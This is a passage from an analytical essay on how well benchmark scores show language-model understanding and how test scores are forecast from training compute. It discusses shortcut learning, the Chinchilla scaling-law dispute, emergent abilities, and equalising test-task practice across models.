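The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion is too. One can dispute the second premise, that the model passed, by asking whether 77% is a pass or whether the model had seen the answers. In these cases, though, the problem is with the first premise, that anything that passes must understand. All the evidence for it comes from people, who choose the right warrant by following the argument in the question because they have no other practical way to do it. No person prepares by reading hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs and noting how often "nobody" goes with contradiction.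 The evidence therefore supports the premise only for people. Extending it to a model assumes that the model has no other way to pass either, and on these tests that assumption was false.

Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that inferring understanding from a passed test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A system that understands will pass, but a system could also pass without understanding. He compares this to finding that the cookies are gone, which does not show who took them.

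Roitblat is right about the logic, but the point proves less than it may seem to. Doctors reason from symptoms to diseases in the same way, and so does anyone who concludes from a conversation that the other person has understood. Such reasoning never amounts to proof, but it can be strong when the rival explanations would have led to a different result. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of understanding after the result = odds before × P(result | understanding) / P(result | shortcut)

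A score isn't evidence of understanding if a shortcut would produce it just as reliably. This was roughly true of MultiNLI, where BERT scored 84% whether or not it followed the word-overlap rule. A model that follows the rule scores near zero on the HANS pairs that break it, so a high score on those pairs would be strong evidence that the model isn't following the rule.

Roitblat accepts something like this, since he calls for experiments designed to test whether a competence is general. He also does not object to benchmarks whose task is itself the goal, such as reading medical scans, because there the method matters less than the result. His logical point applies to sceptics too, since showing that a shortcut could have produced a score does not show that it did. He therefore needs his other argument to support his wider thesis that current and foreseeable generative models cannot reach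 general intelligence. That argument is that people still do the hard parts, such as framing the problem and choosing how to represent it, and leave the machine to adjust numbers.

### What controlled variants can rule out

Defenders of testing can reasonably reply that HANS and the balanced argument items, which researchers used to expose this problem, are tests too. These controlled variants change questions so that a particular shortcut no longer works but the ability being tested still does. A model that passes is therefore not relying on that shortcut.

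This approach covers only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on balanced items, it scored above chance again, which they attributed to regularities that link claims with warrants. Failing a variant also doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin, but nobody would infer from this mistake that those people don't understand English.

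No set of test variants can rule out every shortcut, but each new kind leaves fewer shortcuts that would still work. A rule that works for word order, conditionals and comparisons, in vocabulary the model did not train on, starts to resemble grammar. BERT in 2019 was far from that. McCoy and colleagues took the version trained on HANS-like examples and ran it on another group's test, which used comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On examples where the surface cue gives the wrong answer, the added training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

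### Later models, and Fodor's case against benchmarks

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a harder inference test, for which people wrote sentence pairs in three rounds and tried to find ones that a strong model got wrong. After training on such pairs, RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT, scored about 86% on MultiNLI but only 43% on the last two rounds. A version given only the hypothesis scored about 42% on those rounds, so adding the premise raised the score by roughly one point. The score is low partly because the writers were looking for pairs that models get wrong.

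Chat models do better on ordinary inference questions, but their answers have also been sensitive to controlled changes. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) collects several examples. GPT-4's accuracy on a logical inference problem fell from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and reordered the premises. Across five versions of questions about a character's false beliefs, GPT-4 scored almost 100% on some and zero on two. When researchers reworded various questions, ChatGPT changed between 20% and 40% of its answers. These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

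Fodor argues more broadly that benchmark scores are a very poor guide to any competence that carries over to other tasks. Developers aim at the benchmarks, and he compares the effect to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes them less predictive of performance on other tasks. In one study he cites, training language models on the practice portions of several reading datasets doubled their performance, and training on some benchmarks made them worse at others. He also cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and people in industry who had used benchmarks to make decisions. Most doubted that the scores had much to do with real tasks.

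The best answer to Fodor is that models differ in how fragile they are, and that this fragility can shrink. In his own evidence, adding an irrelevant detail to an arithmetic problem lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, a newer model, by 17. People are also inconsistent when the wording changes. He replies that people slip because of limited memory or attention, whereas models fail because they never learned the structure of the problem. But a drop in accuracy does not by itself show which of these explanations is correct.

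Fodor's case against the "reasoning models" of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, depended more on theory. He granted that they were too new for anyone to have evaluated them properly, but argued that a system trained to match plausible steps has no evident mechanism for learning a problem's underlying structure. This assumes that absorbing statistical patterns differs from learning structure, which may not always be true. After extra training on HANS-like pairs, BERT could handle a kind of relative clause missing from that training. Fodor reasonably asked for independent tests on new problems before anyone believed the makers' claims. The results of such tests count for or against his theory as well as the models.

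### Benchmarks presented as general

MultiNLI is one of the tasks in GLUE, a benchmark whose makers presented it as an evaluation of general language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to the word "general". It compares GLUE and ImageNet to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

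Raji and colleagues don't object to benchmarks for well-defined jobs such as speech recognition, where one can check whether the test resembles the job, but "language understanding" has no comparable job to check against. They argue that designers of a real test of language understanding would have chosen tasks systematically or from a theory of the ability, but in practice the designers used whatever was easy to get. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

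Being finite does not seem to disqualify a benchmark, since every test is a finite sample. A vocabulary test contains a tiny and somewhat arbitrary part of a language, yet we can use it to estimate fairly well how many other words a person knows. But the makers of a benchmark still need to show by measurement that it predicts results outside itself before they call it general.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. About 39% of the benchmarks included questions chosen because the material was readily available, a practice Raji and colleagues criticize. These percentages are approximate because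 two reviewers of the same article often disagreed (their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same ability. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities and the benchmarks measure them, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and the rest for safety. Capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label. Benchmarks with the same design, such as how answers are scored, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias tests,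 although it is often the only bias result that developers publish.

The agreement among capability benchmarks fits the high correlations that Kearns reports. Since Desai and colleagues left out tasks that need more than one exchange, we can't tell whether the agreement comes from a broad ability or from skill at exam questions. Differences in model size may also explain much of it. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest probably beat the smallest at nearly everything. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore decent evidence that a model does well on benchmarks in general, but much weaker evidence about its reasoning in particular.

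### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find a similar gap in the claim that intelligence grows with compute. Their *weak* scaling hypothesis is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law of training compute. They consider it falsifiable, because the loss curve could flatten, but uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. Their *strong* hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge, suddenly and unpredictably, as loss falls. They consider this one important but unfalsifiable, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If an ability fails to appear, a believer can always wait for the next model.

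They connect the two hypotheses through what they call the compression hypothesis, which they illustrate from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI. On this view, a model has to learn the process that produced a text to predict it really well. The inference datasets suggest that a model can learn a great deal about that process without learning the part people care about. SNLI's hypothesis sentences partly reflected the habits of the hurried workers who wrote them, and fastText predicted the labels by learning those habits.

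Calling the weak hypothesis uninteresting seems too harsh. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves say, engineers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train and on how much data before they pay for the run. Defenders of the strong hypothesis can easily save it by dropping the claim that new abilities are unpredictable. Compute could still produce abilities if they were predictable, and their apparent suddenness may come partly from all-or-nothing scoring.

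Knowing what to measure is harder. People trust tests of human abilities partly because the results correlate and partly because there is an account of what the abilities are for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no such account for language models. They don't conclude that models lack the abilities, since something can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers. They also point to evidence that doesn't depend on scores. Researchers who examined the internals of a model trained on the board game Othello found a representation of the board that affected the model's moves. Such work examines the model's method, which Roitblat says a score cannot reveal, but a board game is far simpler than a language.

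Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers predict exactly which abilities a larger model will have, and register the hypothesis and the analysis before running the test. A test can disprove a prediction that names the task, the score and the amount of compute.

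## Forecasting language-model scores from training compute

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin wanted predictions that specify the task, the score and the amount of compute before anyone runs the test. Predicting a language model's score this way usually takes two calculations. The first estimates loss from compute, and the second estimates the score from that loss.

### From compute to loss

The standard formula for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

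L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

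Hoffmann's team used their results to plan a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so splitting ten times the compute evenly means multiplying both N and D by √10, or about 3.16:

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by only 4%, although it removes 29% of the part above the floor.

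The even split was the paper's main practical finding. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that, with ten times the compute, developers train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. A run reaches its lowest loss if the learning rate shrinks on a schedule that matches the run's length. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so they overestimated the loss that shorter runs could have reached with schedules matched to their length.

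Chinchilla tested the new advice. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, trained on about a quarter as much text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of a mixed collection called the Pile. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Part of the gain may have come from other changes, including a better method of adjusting the parameters during training. Still, two models with the same compute scored seven points apart, so forecasting a score from compute also requires knowing how the developer divided it between model size and training text.

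### The dispute over the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants fit the experiments badly. They did not have the data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a graph in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot to within about 0.01. They traced the bad fit to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical run. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them. Hoffmann's team have confirmed the early stop.

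| | Published constants | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the compute, split evenly | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit removes a mismatch between Chinchilla's training, which used 20 tokens per parameter, and the formula Hoffmann's team published, which recommended about 70. The two sets of constants give losses for Chinchilla that are less than 0.04 apart, but they imply very different compute requirements for losses well below Chinchilla's. Under the published constants, reaching a loss of 1.80 would take about 220 times Chinchilla's compute, while under the refit no amount of compute would be enough, because 1.80 is below the lowest loss the refitted formula allows.

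Hoffmann's team also reported that the exponent linking the best model size to compute lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reread the same graph with a more precise method and got an interval over forty times as wide, centred near 0.50. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so the correction did not change the practical advice.

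A formula can describe finished experiments well and still forecast badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this by fitting the formula to the smaller training runs and predicting the larger ones. The formula described Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them, but when it had to extrapolate, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. The best results in their experiments curved slightly away from a straight line, so a trend fitted to the smallest models differed from one fitted to the largest.

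Developers also depart from the even split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some models train on far more text than the formula recommends because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens needs the same training compute as Chinchilla, but the refitted formula gives it a loss of 2.03 instead of 1.97. Keeping the even split but using a tenth of the compute would give 2.05, so choosing the smaller model raises the loss almost as much as cutting compute by nine tenths. A forecaster who knows only the total compute could easily be wrong by that much.

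### From loss to a test score

Converting loss into a score is harder, because loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular test. A model's average loss may improve while its predictions on the few kinds of text that matter for the test stay the same or get worse. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 14 points on MMLU's anatomy questions but scored 32% on college mathematics, where Gopher had scored 37%, even though Chinchilla was better at predicting mathematical text in the Pile. A five-point difference on one short subject test may well be chance, but such chance variation also makes scores harder to forecast.

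*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and one wrong answer 15%, with the rest spread thinly over other words. It picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 30% and the same wrong answer 35%. Its loss on the right answer is much lower, at 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it picks the wrong answer. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, which ordinary scaling laws do not cover.

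Some forecasters relate scores directly to compute, without using loss. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) does this for two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did about as well as guessing, and some did worse because they could not follow the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but individual models' scores varied much more around the trend.

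These slopes are useful as rough guides, though Denain estimated them after the results were known. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones that used the same compute, so the slopes probably include some of the benefit of better methods, as the ImageNet slope did. Denain also left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates. Some of those models use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and inference, which a trend in ordinary training compute does not include.

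### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts of this kind for GPT-4 and published them in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). To forecast loss, it measured smaller models' loss on its internal code, fitted a power law to the results, and extrapolated to GPT-4's compute. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of that compute. GPT-4's final loss almost exactly matched the forecast.

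This is a remarkable result for such a long extrapolation. It is compatible with the 2026 finding that the loss formula forecasts poorly across large gaps, because the two tasks differ. Hoffmann's formula has to give the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text, whereas OpenAI only had to fit one line through models it had trained in a consistent way. Forecasting is much easier for a developer who controls the whole training recipe than for an outsider.

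OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model passes a problem if its code runs correctly on the tests supplied. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The score was the average logarithm of the pass rate, where a problem's pass rate is the chance that one attempt will succeed. The predictions were again very accurate, but only for part of the benchmark. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The graph in the report shows the third-easiest group.

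OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the hardest problems. If the small models never solve a problem, their pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm, so there is no trend to extend. The method therefore works only for problems that small models already solve sometimes. OpenAI could not have used it to predict when a model would first solve a problem that no earlier model had solved, which is the kind of forecast people usually want. Outsiders also could not repeat the exercise, because OpenAI reported compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total.

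Trends from smaller models do not always hold for larger ones. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision, given what the person knew at the time. In these examples, good decisions lead to losses and bad ones to wins. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, a pattern called inverse scaling. GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors, although extending the trend would have predicted a very poor score.

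### How well such forecasts do in general

A company may publish only its successful forecasts, so testing many at once is better. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, published by Epoch AI, back-tested forecasts by hiding the results of larger models, predicting them from smaller ones and comparing the two. Forecasts of average scores across many tasks were moderately accurate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, they missed by about 6 percentage points on average when extrapolating to ten times the compute. Forecasts for single tasks missed by about 18 points, though this was still better than guessing or using each task's past average.

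How much a 6-point error matters depends on how far scores move. If they rise by about the 12 points that Denain found for GPQA Diamond, a 6-point error is half the change. The forecaster would have the direction right and perhaps the size of the improvement to within a factor of two. For a single task, an 18-point error could be larger than the improvement. Forecasts of average scores are more accurate because some tasks score above the forecast and others below, so the errors partly cancel.

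Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed another approach in 2024, which they called observational scaling. Instead of training a series of models, which is expensive, they used the published scores of about a hundred existing ones. A few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in those scores, and families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into these factors. This put models from different developers on a common scale, which could help forecast results on harder tasks. Because the method partly forecasts test scores from other test scores, its success is weaker support for the claim about compute than it may appear. It also provides little evidence about abilities that none of the tests measure.

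Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined existing data on how task scores relate to loss and found that, after a suitable transformation of the score, a straight line fit the relation closely in only 39% of cases. The other 61% may still be predictable, since a relation that follows a smooth curve would also fail this test. Their finding that changes to the set-up that look harmless could completely change the trend seems to me more damaging to forecasters. A forecaster who has found a regular trend for one version of a test can't assume that a slightly different version will follow it.

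### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. Scores on tasks that test these abilities stay near chance across several model sizes and then rise steeply, as on the modular arithmetic task that Kearns cites.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An all-or-nothing rule, such as exact match, gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each of which succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. Suppose also that the chance of an error on each step follows a smooth power law and halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

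| Relative compute | Chance of error on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 40% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 8 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 9.5 | 60% |

The underlying skill improves without any sudden jump in this example. The number of correct steps rises most at the beginning, when the exact-match score hardly moves. The first tenfold increase in compute triples that number, but the two smallest models would both probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, so a researcher would conclude that the increase had achieved nothing. Two further tenfold increases then raise the score from almost nothing to 35%, which looks like a new ability.

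The arithmetic also shows why the logarithm of the pass rate was a good choice for GPT-4. The logarithm of p¹⁰ is 10 × log p, so taking logarithms undoes the effect of requiring ten successes in a row. But this only works when the pass rate is large enough to measure. The smallest model in the table would succeed, on average, about once in ten million attempts.

Schaeffer and his co-authors convincingly explain where a jump can come from, but I would not conclude that emergence is merely an illusion. For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run at all. Someone who needs the whole answer gets almost no use from the model that averages 6 correct steps out of 10 and a good deal from the one that averages 9.5. For that person the jump is real, even if a researcher with a finer measure could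 have predicted it.

Forecasters also need to have the finer measure before they make the forecast. The task in the table has ten known steps that are independent and equally difficult, but real tasks seldom come with such a list, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Partial credit may not help with multiple-choice questions either, because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which can make the forecast fail. Training on material similar to the test can also make a score start rising sharply at a smaller model size, as an experiment in the next section shows.

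### The dispute over "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020), posted on the internet forum LessWrong, was an early attempt to forecast practical usefulness from compute. Finnveden started with the published scores of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and seven smaller versions of it. These models had answered questions after seeing at most a few dozen examples in the prompt, with no further training. Finnveden asked how much more compute a model would need to get nearly everything right.

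Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. Finnveden plotted the scores against loss rather than model size, because all eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which favoured the small ones. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues then gave an estimate of the compute needed for each level of loss. Most categories improved at similar rates, with three exceptions. Scores for arithmetic and for unscrambling letters stayed flat and then rose sharply, while scores on Adversarial NLI, whose writers had looked for questions that models get wrong, had barely begun to improve.

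A straight line reaches the maximum score sooner than an S-shaped curve, and Finnveden pointed out that with noisy data it is hard to tell where an S-curve will bend until well after the bend. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, at a cost of around $1 billion, but thought five or six orders of magnitude more likely to be enough, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better methods and cheaper hardware might bring that down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade. Finnveden expected that such a model would be easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling and routine research help, but probably could not automate most of the economy.

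Julian Michael, a language-processing researcher who had worked on GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE, objected to inferring usefulness from scores. He allowed that it might be possible to extrapolate the scores, but argued that when a model reaches the top of a benchmark, this may show only that the benchmark no longer measures progress toward the goal. His example was the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with their grammar marked by hand. Researchers had hoped that solving grammar would provide a foundation for understanding language. Programs now make fewer errors on the Treebank than the people who marked it, but this did not provide that foundation, and nobody knew quite what to do with the grammatical diagrams the programs produced.

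Michael also distrusted comparisons with people. The workers who label such tests often disagree because they have no context and no stake in the answer. When a model matches their accuracy, the test may be too noisy to measure finer differences, so the result doesn't establish that the model is reliable enough for a job. Jobs also involve much that these tests leave out. A journalist has to decide what is news, whom to call and which sources to trust. A customer-service system has to take the right actions in a company's software, and connecting it to that software may be most of the work.

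Finnveden's best reply was that GPT-3 was given only a handful of examples, too few to learn the quirks of each test, whereas BERT had learned the quirks of MultiNLI from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. GPT-3's scores should therefore be a fairer sample of what it could do with other questions of similar difficulty. This seems right, but it removes only one source of shortcuts, and a model might still have learned others in its general training. Michael answered that the difficulty had moved from choosing good training examples to writing good prompts, and that behaviour in unusual cases would depend on the wording. Fodor reports that ChatGPT was sensitive to rewording, which supports Michael's answer for models of that period.

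The forecast has held up fairly well. In 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and Finnveden added them to the earlier graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. PaLM's average score was right on the curve fitted to the GPT-3 models. It did better than forecast on SuperGLUE and worse on factual questions, filling in missing words and working out what a pronoun refers to.

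Finnveden was cautious about this success. The average gave a small test as much weight as a large suite, and two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the curve. The compute estimates also depended on the older scaling laws, and Hoffmann's team had just shown that following those laws used compute inefficiently. One reader overlaid the old and new curves and estimated that a hundredth of the compute might now be enough. Finnveden replied that the losses in the two papers were not comparable. Loss per token depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so a curve that converts one developer's loss into a score may not work for another's.

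By 2023 GPT-4 could be added to the graph, using outsiders' estimates of its compute. OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4's average on those four was again on trend. It beat the forecast on grade-school science questions but fell short on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading questions that require arithmetic. Finnveden thought it might be slightly below the trend after accounting for better methods. Four nearly solved benchmarks are a weak test, but the pattern resembles Owen's finding that forecasts were good for the average and poor for some individual benchmarks.

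Michael's objection was about what a nearly perfect score would be worth. He had not denied that the curves would continue, so none of this counts against him. The evidence on his objection is mixed. By 2022 Finnveden too expected newer and harder benchmarks, such as MMLU, to be more informative than the ones on the graph. Merali's experiment with office tasks partly supports each side. The best models working alone did better than unaided professionals, roughly as Finnveden had expected of models that do well on exams. But people helped by a strong model did no better work than people helped by a weak one, which is closer to Michael's view that the value of a system depends on everything around it.

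## Giving every model the same practice before the test

A forecast of test scores from compute assumes that the models are about equally prepared for the test. Developers' training choices have made this assumption less and less reliable. In late 2023, technical reports began to mention question-and-answer material in the main training text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared different mixtures of training text partly by their benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further. It ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, keeps only the top tenth of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out to measure how much of newer models' advantage comes from this kind of practice.

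### Older and newer models at equal compute

They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. All were base models, which means their makers had not given them further training as chatbots. The team divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, and fitted this formula to each benchmark:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

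Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point on the logarithmic scale of compute where scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models that used the same compute. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The team then fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on example questions. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through each set three times, which took very little compute compared with its original training. The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored no better than random guessing improved by more than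 ten points.

After fine-tuning, models with more compute still scored higher, and the formula fitted better, explaining 99% of the variance on MMLU instead of 94%. The team also checked whether their training settings favoured the older models. When they gave each newer model the best of five settings and left the older models' settings unchanged, the MMLU gap was still only half a point.

Giving practice to copies of the older models also recreated the newer models' lead. The practised copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models did. Further practice for both groups reduced the gap to 0.6 points.

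Memorised test questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer models had almost no lead. When the team presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to continuations cut their lead to less than a point. The newer models seem to have become better at multiple choice, but they don't necessarily have more knowledge for the same compute.

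On harder benchmarks, equal practice removed less of the lead:

| Benchmark | Gap at equal compute before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU Pro (ten options per question) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

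The remaining gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH are statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice, which they had chosen for MMLU and GSM8K, was not similar enough to these two tests. They have some support for this on MMLU Pro, where the gap was 1.6 points and no longer significant after they cut the answer options from ten to four. They have no such experiment for MATH, so newer models may actually be better at hard mathematics. The gap on GPQA disappeared, but this means little because models of this size hardly beat guessing on it.

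The newer models may still have had an advantage on GSM8K beyond practice. A separate analysis in the same paper estimates that advantage at zero, but with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a lead of six points would still be compatible with the data. The evidence against such an advantage is much stronger for MMLU, where the standard error is 0.9 points.

These results also affect estimates of algorithmic progress, the improvement in scores that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Once every model had practised, progress in scores per unit of compute since November 2023 looked about six times smaller. Developers had still achieved something useful. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after training with similar compute, and a model that small is much cheaper to run.

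### What each pair of scores measures

In an invented example, models A and B used the same training compute, but A scores 40% on a test and B scores 55%. After practising on the same material, both score 60%.

The first scores, 40% and 55%, measure how well each model does on the test as its maker delivered it, including any practice it has already had, while the second scores, both 60%, measure how well each can do after the same preparation. A gained 20 points and B gained 5, which suggests that B's original lead came from earlier practice. If B had finished at 70%, it would still have led by ten points, and we would look for another cause, such as better training methods.

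Which pair of scores matters depends on how the buyer will use the model. B is the better choice for someone who will use the model as it comes, on questions like those in the test, but someone who plans to fine-tune it for the job has no reason to prefer B. Neither pair shows how the models would do on work unlike the test.

The second comparison also depends on giving enough practice. If more practice would raise A's score but not B's, stopping early would make B look better than it is. If the test's faulty questions capped scores at 60%, two models of very different ability could both finish there and wrongly look equal. Testing a third model with ten times the compute would help to check for a cap, since without one it should score well above 60%.

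Giving every model the same practice is meant to offset the advantage some models already have from practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes from elsewhere took it up. Banning practice for language models would be even harder, because outsiders usually cannot see the training data.

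### Practice moves the point where scores start to rise

Equal practice also changes how emergent abilities appear. Schaeffer and his co-authors attribute these apparent jumps largely to all-or-nothing scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models on MMLU at several stages of fine-tuning. At each stage, they estimated how much compute a model needs to score above chance and how well a straight line fits the scores when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

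| Practice examples | Compute at which scores start to rise (FLOP) | Variance explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

After models trained on 64,000 practice examples, their scores started to rise at about one twenty-third of the original compute. A small model may know some of the answers but be unable to use the multiple-choice format, and many small models strongly favor option A. Practice with the format lets their scores reflect what they know. The jump on MMLU remained under a finer scoring rule that uses the probability given to each option, so the metric cannot fully explain the jump.

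Forecasters can learn more from small models if those models have practised first. But a forecast based on them may be wrong for a model released without that practice.

### How far benchmarks agree after equal practice

Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that they rank models reliably, as ImageNet did. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) examines whether giving language models equal practice would make their rankings reliable too.

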